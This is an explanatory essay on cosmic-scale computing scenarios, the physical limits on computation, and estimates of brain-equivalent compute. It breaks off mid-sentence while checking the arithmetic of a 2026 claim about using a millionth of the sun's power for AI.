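# Reasoning from Cosmic-Scale Computing Scenarios to Present Assumptions about AI, Intelligence and Reality

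## Computing at cosmic scale and the steps of reasoning from it

Cosmic-scale computing would use the matter of whole planets or the energy of whole stars. Nobody has built a computer near that scale. The idea appears in science fiction, speculative essays and a modest number of papers by physicists and philosophers. People have nonetheless concluded from it that our world may be a simulation, that intelligence is a quantity of computation, that AI can still improve by enormous factors, and that small choices today have vast consequences.

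The scenarios also appear in current arguments about AI. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, write that anyone who follows the discussion will eventually encounter the claim that the world becomes unrecognisable a few years after machines take over AI research, with molecular nanotechnology, spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light, and swarms of collectors around the sun.

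### Where the scenarios came from

Isaac Asimov's short story *The Last Question* (1956) is an early version. It begins in 2061 with Multivac, a computer with miles of machinery that has just worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight. Over trillions of years its successors serve first planets, then galaxies, then all of humanity at once, and eventually each machine designs its replacement. In every era someone asks the computer of the day how to reverse entropy (the running-down of the universe), and it replies that the data are insufficient. The computer finds the answer only after the last star has gone out. Asimov's machines shrink as well as grow. A planet's computer covers a hundred square miles at one point and fits inside a spaceship later, and the last ones sit mostly outside ordinary space.

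The Dyson sphere, the best-known piece of cosmic engineering, is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described it in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the general idea of rebuilding a planetary system for energy back to science fiction of the 1930s. Dyson wanted to help astronomers find alien civilisations that had no wish to send signals. He reasoned that an old civilisation would outgrow its planet and surround its star with a shell of inhabited material. The shell would absorb the starlight and give off the waste heat as infrared radiation, which telescopes on Earth could look for. Using our own solar system as a test case, he calculated that the mass of Jupiter, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the sun, would make a layer two or three metres thick. Taking Jupiter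 apart would require as much energy as the sun gives off in 800 years.

Dyson's paper described the shell as a place to live, and later writers added the computers. Most people who use the idea today also picture a Dyson swarm, made of many collectors on separate orbits, rather than a solid shell. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), Dyson called the idea "a little joke" in a 2008 interview.

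The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a ranking of civilisations by the power they use in 1964. His Type I stood for roughly what humanity used at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III the output of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Later authors moved Type I up to a round 10¹⁶ watts and allowed decimals, with the formula

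K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity in 2015, at 1.7 × 10¹³ watts, comes out at 0.72. A civilisation with a complete Dyson swarm is Type II.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the standard formulation of the idea that machines could design better machines, which Asimov had used as a plot device. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't involve stars or planets, but it later gave writers a reason to think that somebody might reach them quickly.

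From the 1980s, writers described the minds themselves running on computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within about fifty years, and he imagined a robot surgeon that transfers a patient's mind to a machine one layer of brain tissue at a time. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is about people who live on as software copies. One character argues that a mind's pattern is enough for it to exist, without any particular computer to run it.

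In the late 1990s several authors combined these ideas. Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), which he warned had not been peer-reviewed, described a computer made of Dyson shells of computing material, nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs hot on direct starlight, and each shell further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. A mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, estimated that a single shell would use about 30% of the star's energy and a nested set 80 to 90%, and that the nested set would have at least 10¹⁵ times the thinking capacity of the human population. SF Encyclopedia's *Dyson Sphere* entry cites a fictional forerunner, the concentric spheres of Colin Kapp's *Cageworld* novels from the 1980s, though Kapp's spheres were for people.

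The "J-brain" in that title is a Jupiter brain, a single computer with the mass or size of a planet. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out what known physics permits for such objects, and thought the name probably came from Perry Metzger. A compact computer has shorter signal delays than one spread around a star, because no signal travels faster than light, but it has more trouble getting rid of heat. Charles Stross returned the scenario to fiction in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows three generations of a family while humanity's software descendants take the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain.

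### Four terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To total a bill for ten items, each with a price and a quantity, a computer does ten multiplications and nine additions, or 19 FLOP. FLOP/s is the number done per second, and the difference matters because authors quote both. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, does 10²¹ FLOP. Older works often give "operations" or "instructions" per second without saying which kind, and these are not always the same as FLOP.

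An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. When factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add, so a computer that becomes a thousand times larger (3 OOM) and a hundred times more efficient (2 OOM) does 5 OOM more work. A difference of a few OOM is very large. A million seconds is less than two weeks, while a trillion seconds, which is 6 OOM more, is about 31,700 years.

Credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the paper that made the simulation question famous, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) supposes that a certain percentage of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect on them. If that percentage is 20% and you have never had your DNA sequenced, your credence that you carry it should be 20%. This number describes your information, since you either carry the DNA or you don't.

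Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind depends on the pattern of processing, not on the material that carries it out. A chess game on a wooden board and one on a screen are the same game if the moves are the same. People who hold the thesis think conscious experience is like chess in this respect, so a silicon computer that reproduced the processing in your brain closely enough would have experiences too. Bostrom assumes a modest version of the thesis without trying to prove it.

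### What people conclude from the scenarios

Five different kinds of claim come out of this literature, often within a few lines of each other.

A possibility claim is a claim that known physics permits some object or process. Dyson's calculations about Jupiter are one example, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel is another. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's calculation as a success for exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a technology that nobody can yet build could work. A limit claim puts a number on the most that physics allows, as Sandberg does for the density and speed of computers. A date claim is about when something will happen. Good made one when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge later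 quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

The remaining two are about us. A claim about our own position is that we are probably already inside such a scenario, for instance as simulated people. A priority claim is that the stakes are so large that we should act differently now. Good opened his paper with a priority claim, that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

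These steps are easy to confuse because a single example, such as a computer that runs on the full output of the sun, can illustrate all of them.

The possibility claim is that a Dyson swarm could power such a computer. Supporting it requires facts about the sun's output (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts), the supply of matter, orbits and heat, along with at least one design that breaks no known law of physics. The claim doesn't depend on whether anyone would want the computer or what it would be for.

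Suppose somebody then says that this computer could perform at most so many operations per second. The sun's output does not settle that figure, because the number of operations per second is

N = P / E

where P is the power in watts and E is the energy that one operation costs in joules. If an operation costs 10⁻¹² joules, the answer is 4 × 10³⁸ per second. If it costs 10⁻¹⁸ joules, the answer is 4 × 10⁴⁴, a million times more, from the same star. There is a difference in logic as well. One workable design is enough to show that something is possible, whereas a limit has to hold for every design, including those that nobody has thought of. Bostrom is careful about this. He declines to put a confident upper bound on what an advanced civilisation could compute, because physics is incomplete. His figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet is what he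 thinks already-known mechanisms could deliver, so it works as a floor.

Neither the design nor the number contains a date. To get one, a forecaster has to add a starting point, a rate of growth and a reason to expect the growth to go on. If the power that humanity uses grows by a steady fraction r each year, the time it takes to rise from P₀ to P₁ is

t = ln(P₁ / P₀) / ln(1 + r)

The sun's full output is a little over 13 orders of magnitude above the 2015 figure. Reaching it would take about 3,100 years at 1% annual growth, or about 1,040 years at 3%. Dyson used 1% and calculated that growth by a factor of 10¹² would take 3,000 years. He expected growth to continue, "barring accidents", because population presses against resources. He also expected any intelligent species to have such a structure within a few thousand years of industrialising, but he was more reserved about our own case,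 writing "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system".

People who expect a swarm within years of advanced AI replace the growth rate with a different premise. Epoch AI split their argument into two claims: once AI does all AI research, it improves very fast, and enough such AIs could build the technology within a couple of years. The second claim depends on how hard the technology is to build, which does not follow from how clever the builders are. Somebody has to choose a specific technology, state what the AIs can do and what machinery they control, and estimate the time. Epoch AI say almost nobody does this.

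The claim that we are probably simulated people inside a computer of this kind does not depend on when such a computer could be built. Bostrom intends his argument to work equally well if the necessary technology is hundreds of thousands of years away. The claim depends on other assumptions. Computation of the right sort must produce conscious minds, which is where substrate independence comes in. Civilisations with such computers must exist and must use them to run a great many simulations of people like us. We must also lack any evidence that distinguishes us from the simulated people, so that our credence that we are simulated should match their share of the total, as in the DNA example. A physicist could prove that the star-powered computer is possible and calculate its speed without establishing any of these assumptions. Bostrom's own conclusion is also weaker than the claim, since he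 argues only that at least one of three propositions is true, and "we are almost certainly simulated" is one of the three.

The priority claim might be that we should put preventing human extinction ahead of other good causes today because a star-powered computer could support an immense number of happy minds. Even if every earlier claim about the computer's feasibility, speed and date were true, it would still be open whether minds that do not yet exist count morally as much as living people, whether computer minds count at all, and whether, and by how much, anything we do now changes the chance that the computer gets built. We would also need a way to weigh a tiny change in the probability of an enormous good against a near-certain smaller one, such as curing a disease this decade.

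Changing one such premise can even reverse the advice. Good thought that human survival required building an ultraintelligent machine soon. But he forecast that the machine would be the last invention people need make provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A reader who accepts everything else Good wrote about the intelligence explosion but doubts that the machine will be docile has a reason to want it built later.

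## How much computing the laws of physics allow

The speed of a star-powered computer depends on how much energy each operation uses. Physicists have calculated a minimum for part of that energy, the fastest rate at which a system with a given amount of energy can change, and the largest number of bits that a lump of matter can hold. These limits follow from quantum mechanics and thermodynamics (the physics of heat and disorder).

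### Speed and memory

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a state that an observer could reliably tell apart from the old one. The minimum is

t = h / 4E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can do at most 4E/h operations per second.

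In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd applied this bound to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy, including the energy of its mass, is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so the bound is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This total does not depend on how the machine is arranged. If a million logic gates share the energy equally, each gets a millionth of it and runs a million times slower than a single gate would.

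Energy limits speed, and entropy limits memory. The entropy of an object is a measure of how many different states it could be in, and an object with more possible states can store more bits:

I = S / (k ln 2)

where I is the number of bits, S the largest entropy the object can have and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Lloyd estimated the entropy of his kilogram by treating it as pure light in a one-litre box. The light would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and could hold 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Physicists lack a complete theory of matter under such conditions, but the estimate hardly depends on one, since ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold. Lloyd compared the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

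A more general limit, the Bekenstein bound, covers matter in any state. An object with radius R and energy E can hold no more than

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. By this formula a proton could hold 44 bits, as Sandberg calculated, and the ultimate laptop about 10⁴². That is 11 orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate, so for anything less compact than a black hole the entropy calculation usually gives the more useful number. A kilogram that somebody squeezed into a black hole would reach the Bekenstein bound, with only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits because it would be so small, and would still do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd thought it would take a theory of quantum gravity to say whether such a computer could work even in principle.

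He also asked how fast a kilogram could compute if it remained ordinary matter. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and changed state 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Sandberg explains that faster switching takes more energy than the bonds between atoms can withstand, so the material starts to break up. Keeping the computer in one piece therefore lowers its maximum speed by more than ten orders of magnitude.

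Heat is also a problem for the ultimate laptop. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require a computer the size of a milk carton to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the sun.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Those errors produce heat because correcting an error means erasing something. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum cost in 1961. Suppose a computer sets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what the cell held before. Two possible starting states have become one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states of the world in this way, so the difference between them must survive somewhere, normally in the random movement of nearby molecules. Random molecular movement is heat. The least heat per erased bit is

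E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the faint background radiation that the Big Bang left behind, it is a hundred times less.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because a second flip restores it. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs of inputs produce a 0. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann supposed that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, but Landauer showed that he was wrong.

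The sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At this limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, that is enough to erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. If we assume each FLOP erases ten bits, the star-powered computer can do about 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s.

The figure of ten erasures per FLOP is an assumption. A FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one, so a machine that keeps only the answer erases about one number's worth of bits, which is 8 to 64 in common formats. Present circuits erase far more in intermediate steps. With a thousand erasures per FLOP, the result would be about 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

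A computer's temperature also affects how much it can compute. A colder computer uses less energy for each erasure, but it must give off all the energy it takes in as heat, and a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The table still assumes ten erasures per FLOP and ignores losses in converting sunlight into power.

| Working temperature | Least energy per erasure | Speed with the sun's full output | Radius of a sphere that could give off the heat |
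|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 9.6 × 10⁻²¹ J | 4 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP/s | 0.15 times the Earth–sun distance |
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s | 1.7 times |
| 30 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²² J | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP/s | 170 times |

Cooling from 300 K to 30 K allows ten times the computing but requires ten thousand times the radiating surface. Sandberg calculated that the best compromise for a shell that both computes and radiates is a temperature of 6 K and a radius about 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the sun. By his formulas, that shell could perform about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ erasures per second. Sunlight would take 26 days to reach it, and he dismissed it as far too large to be practical.

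A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, gives a higher figure, 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second, because it assumes the computer runs at 2.73 K, exactly the temperature of the background radiation. An object at the same temperature as its surroundings absorbs as much heat as it gives off, so a real machine could get closer to that figure by having a larger surface but could never reach it. The author later relabelled the figure a lower bound because computers can get round Landauer's limit. They can, but the machine described in the post can't reach the figure, so it doesn't establish a lower bound.

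### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing gets around this limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that any computation can be done in steps that lose no information. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. It draws the energy for each step from something like a battery and returns it afterwards. This method takes some extra time and memory.

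This weakens the star-powered calculation considerably. If only one step in a million erases a bit, the same sunlight can power a million times as many steps. If no step erased a bit, the limit would be matter instead of energy. Sandberg puts the material in the solar system outside the sun, leaving out hydrogen and helium, at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, that would do about 10⁶⁶ operations per second, 19 orders of magnitude more than the number of erasures sunlight allows at room temperature. A machine's actual speed depends on how close to reversible it can run, and nobody knows how close a very large computer could get.

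A computer could not avoid erasing information entirely. Error correction turns several wrong states into one right state, so it always erases something. A designer can make errors rare by putting a high energy barrier between a stored 0 and a stored 1. The chance that random heat pushes a bit over a barrier of height B is proportional to e^(−B/kT). With a barrier the size of a chemical bond, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, that factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 K and 3 × 10⁻³² at 100 K. Cooling greatly reduces these errors, but cosmic rays and faulty parts cause errors at any temperature. A computer that observes the outside world also has to erase some of the data it takes in, because it can't run the world backwards to undo an observation.

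Reversible logic also uses more energy per operation when it runs faster. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, bases its calculations on the rule that the heat such logic gives off per second is proportional to the square of its speed. At 3% of full speed, a computer gives off about a thousandth of the heat and uses about a thirtieth of the energy per operation.

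### Heat, size and signal delay

A computer makes heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the volume by eight and the surface by four, so a large enough sphere overheats. If the material makes P watts per cubic metre and can stand a temperature T, the largest radius is

r = 3σT⁴ / P

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The blog post puts the melting point of ordinary matter at 3,600 K, which is generous. A sphere that made heat as densely as a current processor, about 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could then have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the heat density of the human brain the limit is 2 kilometres. A planet-sized sphere would have to make do with 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre.

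Running the processors more slowly therefore allows more computing in total, because the computer can be much larger. The post's example is a proposed kind of logic built from quantum dots (specks of material that trap single electrons), which at full speed could fill a sphere 470 metres in radius. At 3% speed, the radius rises to 470 kilometres. Each cubic metre then does about a thirtieth as many operations per second, but the volume is a billion times larger, so the total rises about 30 million times. Coolant pipes and large external radiators would relax the limit, though the pipes would take up space that processors could use.

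Sandberg's own planet-sized design, Zeus, is an extreme example of this. It is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius, with nearly twice the mass of the Earth. A much larger ball of solid diamond would collapse, because the pressure at its centre would break the bonds between the atoms. Zeus runs at 4 K and can give off only 10 billion watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. Its processors could together do at least 10⁴⁹ operations per second, so it can erase only about one bit for every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Zeus is mostly wiring, with its processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick around the connections.

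The length of those connections limits how fast any single mind inside the machine can think. Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one of its parts takes to change state. In the human brain, both times are around a millisecond. In Zeus, a processor changes state in a trillionth of a second, during which light travels 0.3 millimetres. Each processor therefore changes state tens of billions of times while a signal crosses the planet.

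A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of a tenth of a second or more. Light travels about 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, and Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could spread over at most that distance. Jupiter is about 140,000 kilometres across, so light needs nearly half a second to cross it. A mind that filled a Jupiter-sized computer and needed signals from every part of itself before each new thought would think several times more slowly than a person. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person would have to fit within 30 metres.

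A computer can therefore perform a large number of operations per second without thinking very fast. Minds that don't need to consult each other can share a planet-sized computer without added delay, and if they run slowly, reversible logic increases the total. A single mind that uses the whole planet has an enormous memory but thinks slowly. Sandberg proposes a hierarchy in which small parts work quickly on their own and a slower upper level steps in when they need it. He thinks the human brain already works like this, and that its upper level doesn't notice the delays. Physics doesn't settle whether such a system should count as one mind or a society of minds.

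### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilisation might get more computing from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool as it expands. In 1979 Dyson proposed that life could go on forever with a finite supply of energy by hibernating and thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled.

Krauss and Starkman (2000) argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that computation could not continue forever. Astronomers had recently found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. An accelerating universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and the horizon gives off very faint radiation at a few times 10⁻³⁰ K. Nothing can cool below that temperature just by giving off heat, so erasing a bit always takes at least a certain amount of energy. Only a finite amount of energy is within reach,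 so the number of erasures is finite too. Reversible computing doesn't remove the problem, because the computer must eventually reset its memory.

A few years later the same two physicists, Krauss and Starkman, derived a limit on all future computing within the horizon in *Universal Limits on Computation*. A civilisation that collects energy from further away finds more of it but loses more in bringing it back. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), which summarises the result, says the civilisation gets the most energy by reaching half-way to the horizon, which yields 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon. Under this limit, computing power can't go on doubling every 18 to 24 months for more than about 600 years. Doubling every 18 months for 600 years gives 400 doublings, a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

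Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, made a more local estimate. They calculated that a civilisation could erase 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits if it converted a mass equal to the sun's entirely into energy and used that energy to erase bits at 2.73 K. If it could convert only part of the mass, the total would fall in proportion. A star left to itself converts less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime. They called the estimate conservative because it left out reversible computing.

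Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this to suggest an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. The aliens may be aestivating, or sleeping through the hot season, until the universe is colder. In about 1.4 trillion years the background radiation will have cooled to the temperature of the horizon, and a joule will then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is now. The mass of the Earth alone could then power more erasures than the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg et al. acknowledge that a computer could not achieve the full 10³⁰ gain, because near 10⁻³⁰ K a civilisation the size of a cluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. In their more realistic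 version, computers run at 10⁻⁸ K, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years, and a joule is enough for about 300 million times as many erasures as today.

Bennett, who invented the reversible method, thought the physics of the aestivation hypothesis was wrong. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that erasing bits uses up order, and only sometimes energy. For example, an engine that runs on heat flowing from a hot block to a cold one can drive an eraser that moves disorder out of a computer's memory and into the cold block. This works until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the blocks started from the most disordered state their energy allows. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't affect that number, so waiting for the radiation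 to cool gains nothing. The present universe is full of hot stars, cold planets and other matter that is far from its most disordered state.

They agree that waiting can pay in one situation. Suppose a civilisation has a single store of heat at an even temperature, and the only colder thing available is the background radiation. The number of erasures it can get is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

where x is the temperature of the store divided by that of the background. For a store at 300 K and a background at 3 K, x is 100 and the expression comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background is at 0.03 K, it comes to about 9,990, over a hundred times more. But a civilisation reaches this point only after it has taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every temperature difference in it. Until then it has a reason to take hold of more matter, because even a simple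 insulated box that traps some of the background radiation gives it somewhere to put disorder without losing the later bonus. So aliens who understood this would be busy now, and the puzzle of their absence remains.

The reply is convincing on the point it addresses. Sandberg confirmed to its authors that they had summarised his argument fairly, and the error they found, treating the background radiation as the only place to put waste, does not depend on any detail of the far future. They are more cautious about their own model, which treats the background as an unlimited store of cold, and they warn that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions. The dispute also affects the numbers above, because dividing energy by kT ln 2 gives an upper limit only for a computer that puts all its waste into surroundings at temperature T. The figure of 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits from one solar mass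 assumes such a computer, and also assumes no reversible computing.

### Ceilings and designs

A physical limit on computing speed can rule out a scenario regardless of how the imagined machine works. For example, known physics forbids a one-kilogram computer that does 10⁶⁰ operations per second. The Landauer figures can rule out less, because they hold only for machines that erase bits in surroundings at the stated temperature. A proposed design that exceeds them may contain a mistake, or it may assume reversible logic.

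A physical limit on computing doesn't show that anything close to it is possible. Lloyd wrote that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious designers become. His one encouraging piece of evidence is that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy in their logic gates permits, but that energy is minute. Nearly all the energy in a laptop is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing, and nobody knows how to release it all without destroying the laptop.

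The computing speed that physics allows can be far higher than any known design could reach. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a computer with the mass of Jupiter could do at most 10⁷⁸ operations per second. Bostrom's lower bound for a planet-sized computer was 10⁴². An argument that requires 10⁴⁰ operations per second is safe on either figure, but one that requires 10⁶⁰ can rely only on the physical limit.

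Operations per second are also a limited measure of what a computer can achieve. Converting them into a number of minds, or an amount of possible progress in AI, requires further, very uncertain estimates. Sandberg left software and mathematics out of his calculations, including the limits on what any program can compute and the difficulty of writing a correct one. He thought these might be harder to overcome than the physical limits, and might make some planet-sized computers a waste of money even if somebody could build them.

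## From operations per second to minds

People convert a computing total into a number of minds by dividing it by the amount of computing one human brain does, which nobody has measured. Neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so estimating that amount in FLOP/s requires deciding which parts of the brain's activity a computer would need to reproduce, and in how much detail.

### What a brain costs in FLOP/s

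Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and robot engineers had already written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, counted a million fibres in the optic nerve, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so the retina's work costs

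10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10¹³ instructions per second, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. With the neuron counts in his 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, that method would give 10¹². He also noticed that 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows only 1,000 per neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. The 10¹⁴ figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

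The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In Edge's *The Singularity* he described a hundred trillion connections between neurons, all computing at once, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 per connection. Bostrom used both approaches in his simulation paper. He estimated 10¹⁴ operations per second from the retina, and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ from the number of synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another) and how often they carry signals. The lower figure comes from Moravec's method, so its agreement with Moravec's total is not independent confirmation.

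The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough attempt while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He summarized his four methods in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

He gave the most weight to counting signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would require more computation, but he guessed not much more.

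Carlsmith used his other methods as checks. He pointed out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate motion and signal when something expected fails to appear. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith put little weight on these numbers because the networks may use far more computing than the task requires. He also scaled up from a network that sorts photographs into categories, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up with a person's ten images a second. To do this, he had to guess how much of the visual part of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing full human accuracy would take. His middle guesses gave 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but he called the guesses "very made-up".

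The brain's energy supply provides a looser check. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at Landauer's limit to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or to perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. This isn't a strict upper limit on what a digital substitute would need, since a brain's operations may be nothing like FLOP. Several experts were still confident that the brain runs far below that rate. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%.

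Carlsmith compares his problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Similarly, 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough for a computer to match a brain's performance if somebody had the right software, but fewer might do.

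Nobody has that software, even for small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reports that no simulated worm yet behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes how Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, an old chip whose workings they could observe completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

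### Dividing the total

The numerator in the division is the star-powered computer's speed, about 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s at room temperature with ten erasures per FLOP. The table includes a much more demanding kind of estimate, for simulating a brain in enough physical detail to copy a particular person. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible.

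| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s per brain | Brains at 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by size | 10¹⁴ | 10³² |
| Kurzweil | Connections between neurons | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Bostrom | Retina and synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 10²⁹ to 10³² |
| Carlsmith | Signals across synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10²⁹ to 10³³ |
| Carlsmith | Neural networks that model the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ |
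| Sandberg and Bostrom | Detailed brain emulation | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ | 10²⁸, 10²⁴ or 10²¹ |

The table treats Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations as FLOP, which is only roughly right. Carlsmith's main estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so it gives anything from 10²⁹ to 10³³ brains. The computer's speed is uncertain too. If each FLOP takes a thousand erasures, the computer performs only 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, and the range becomes 10²⁷ to 10³¹.

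About 8 billion people are alive, so 10²⁹ brains is more than 10¹⁹ times the present population. Even the most detailed emulation in the table allows about 100 billion times the present population. A conclusion that requires only vastly more minds than people therefore holds for every row of the table, but the estimates are too uncertain for one that requires the number to within a factor of a thousand.

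The computer also needs memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. At that rate, 10³³ brains would need about 8 × 10⁴⁷ bits, or one bit for every few thousand atomic nuclei heavier than helium in the planets and other bodies orbiting the sun. Physics allows that, but a designer could run short of memory well before running short of solar power.

### A millionth of the sun

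In June 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI company xAI, posted that a millionth of the sun's power would give AI more than a million times humanity's intelligence. The arithmetic behind such a claim is easy to check. A millionth of the sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 20 million times the power humanity used in 2015. Assume that the computers do 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is in the region of what the best current AI chips do with very short, imprecise numbers. They would then run at

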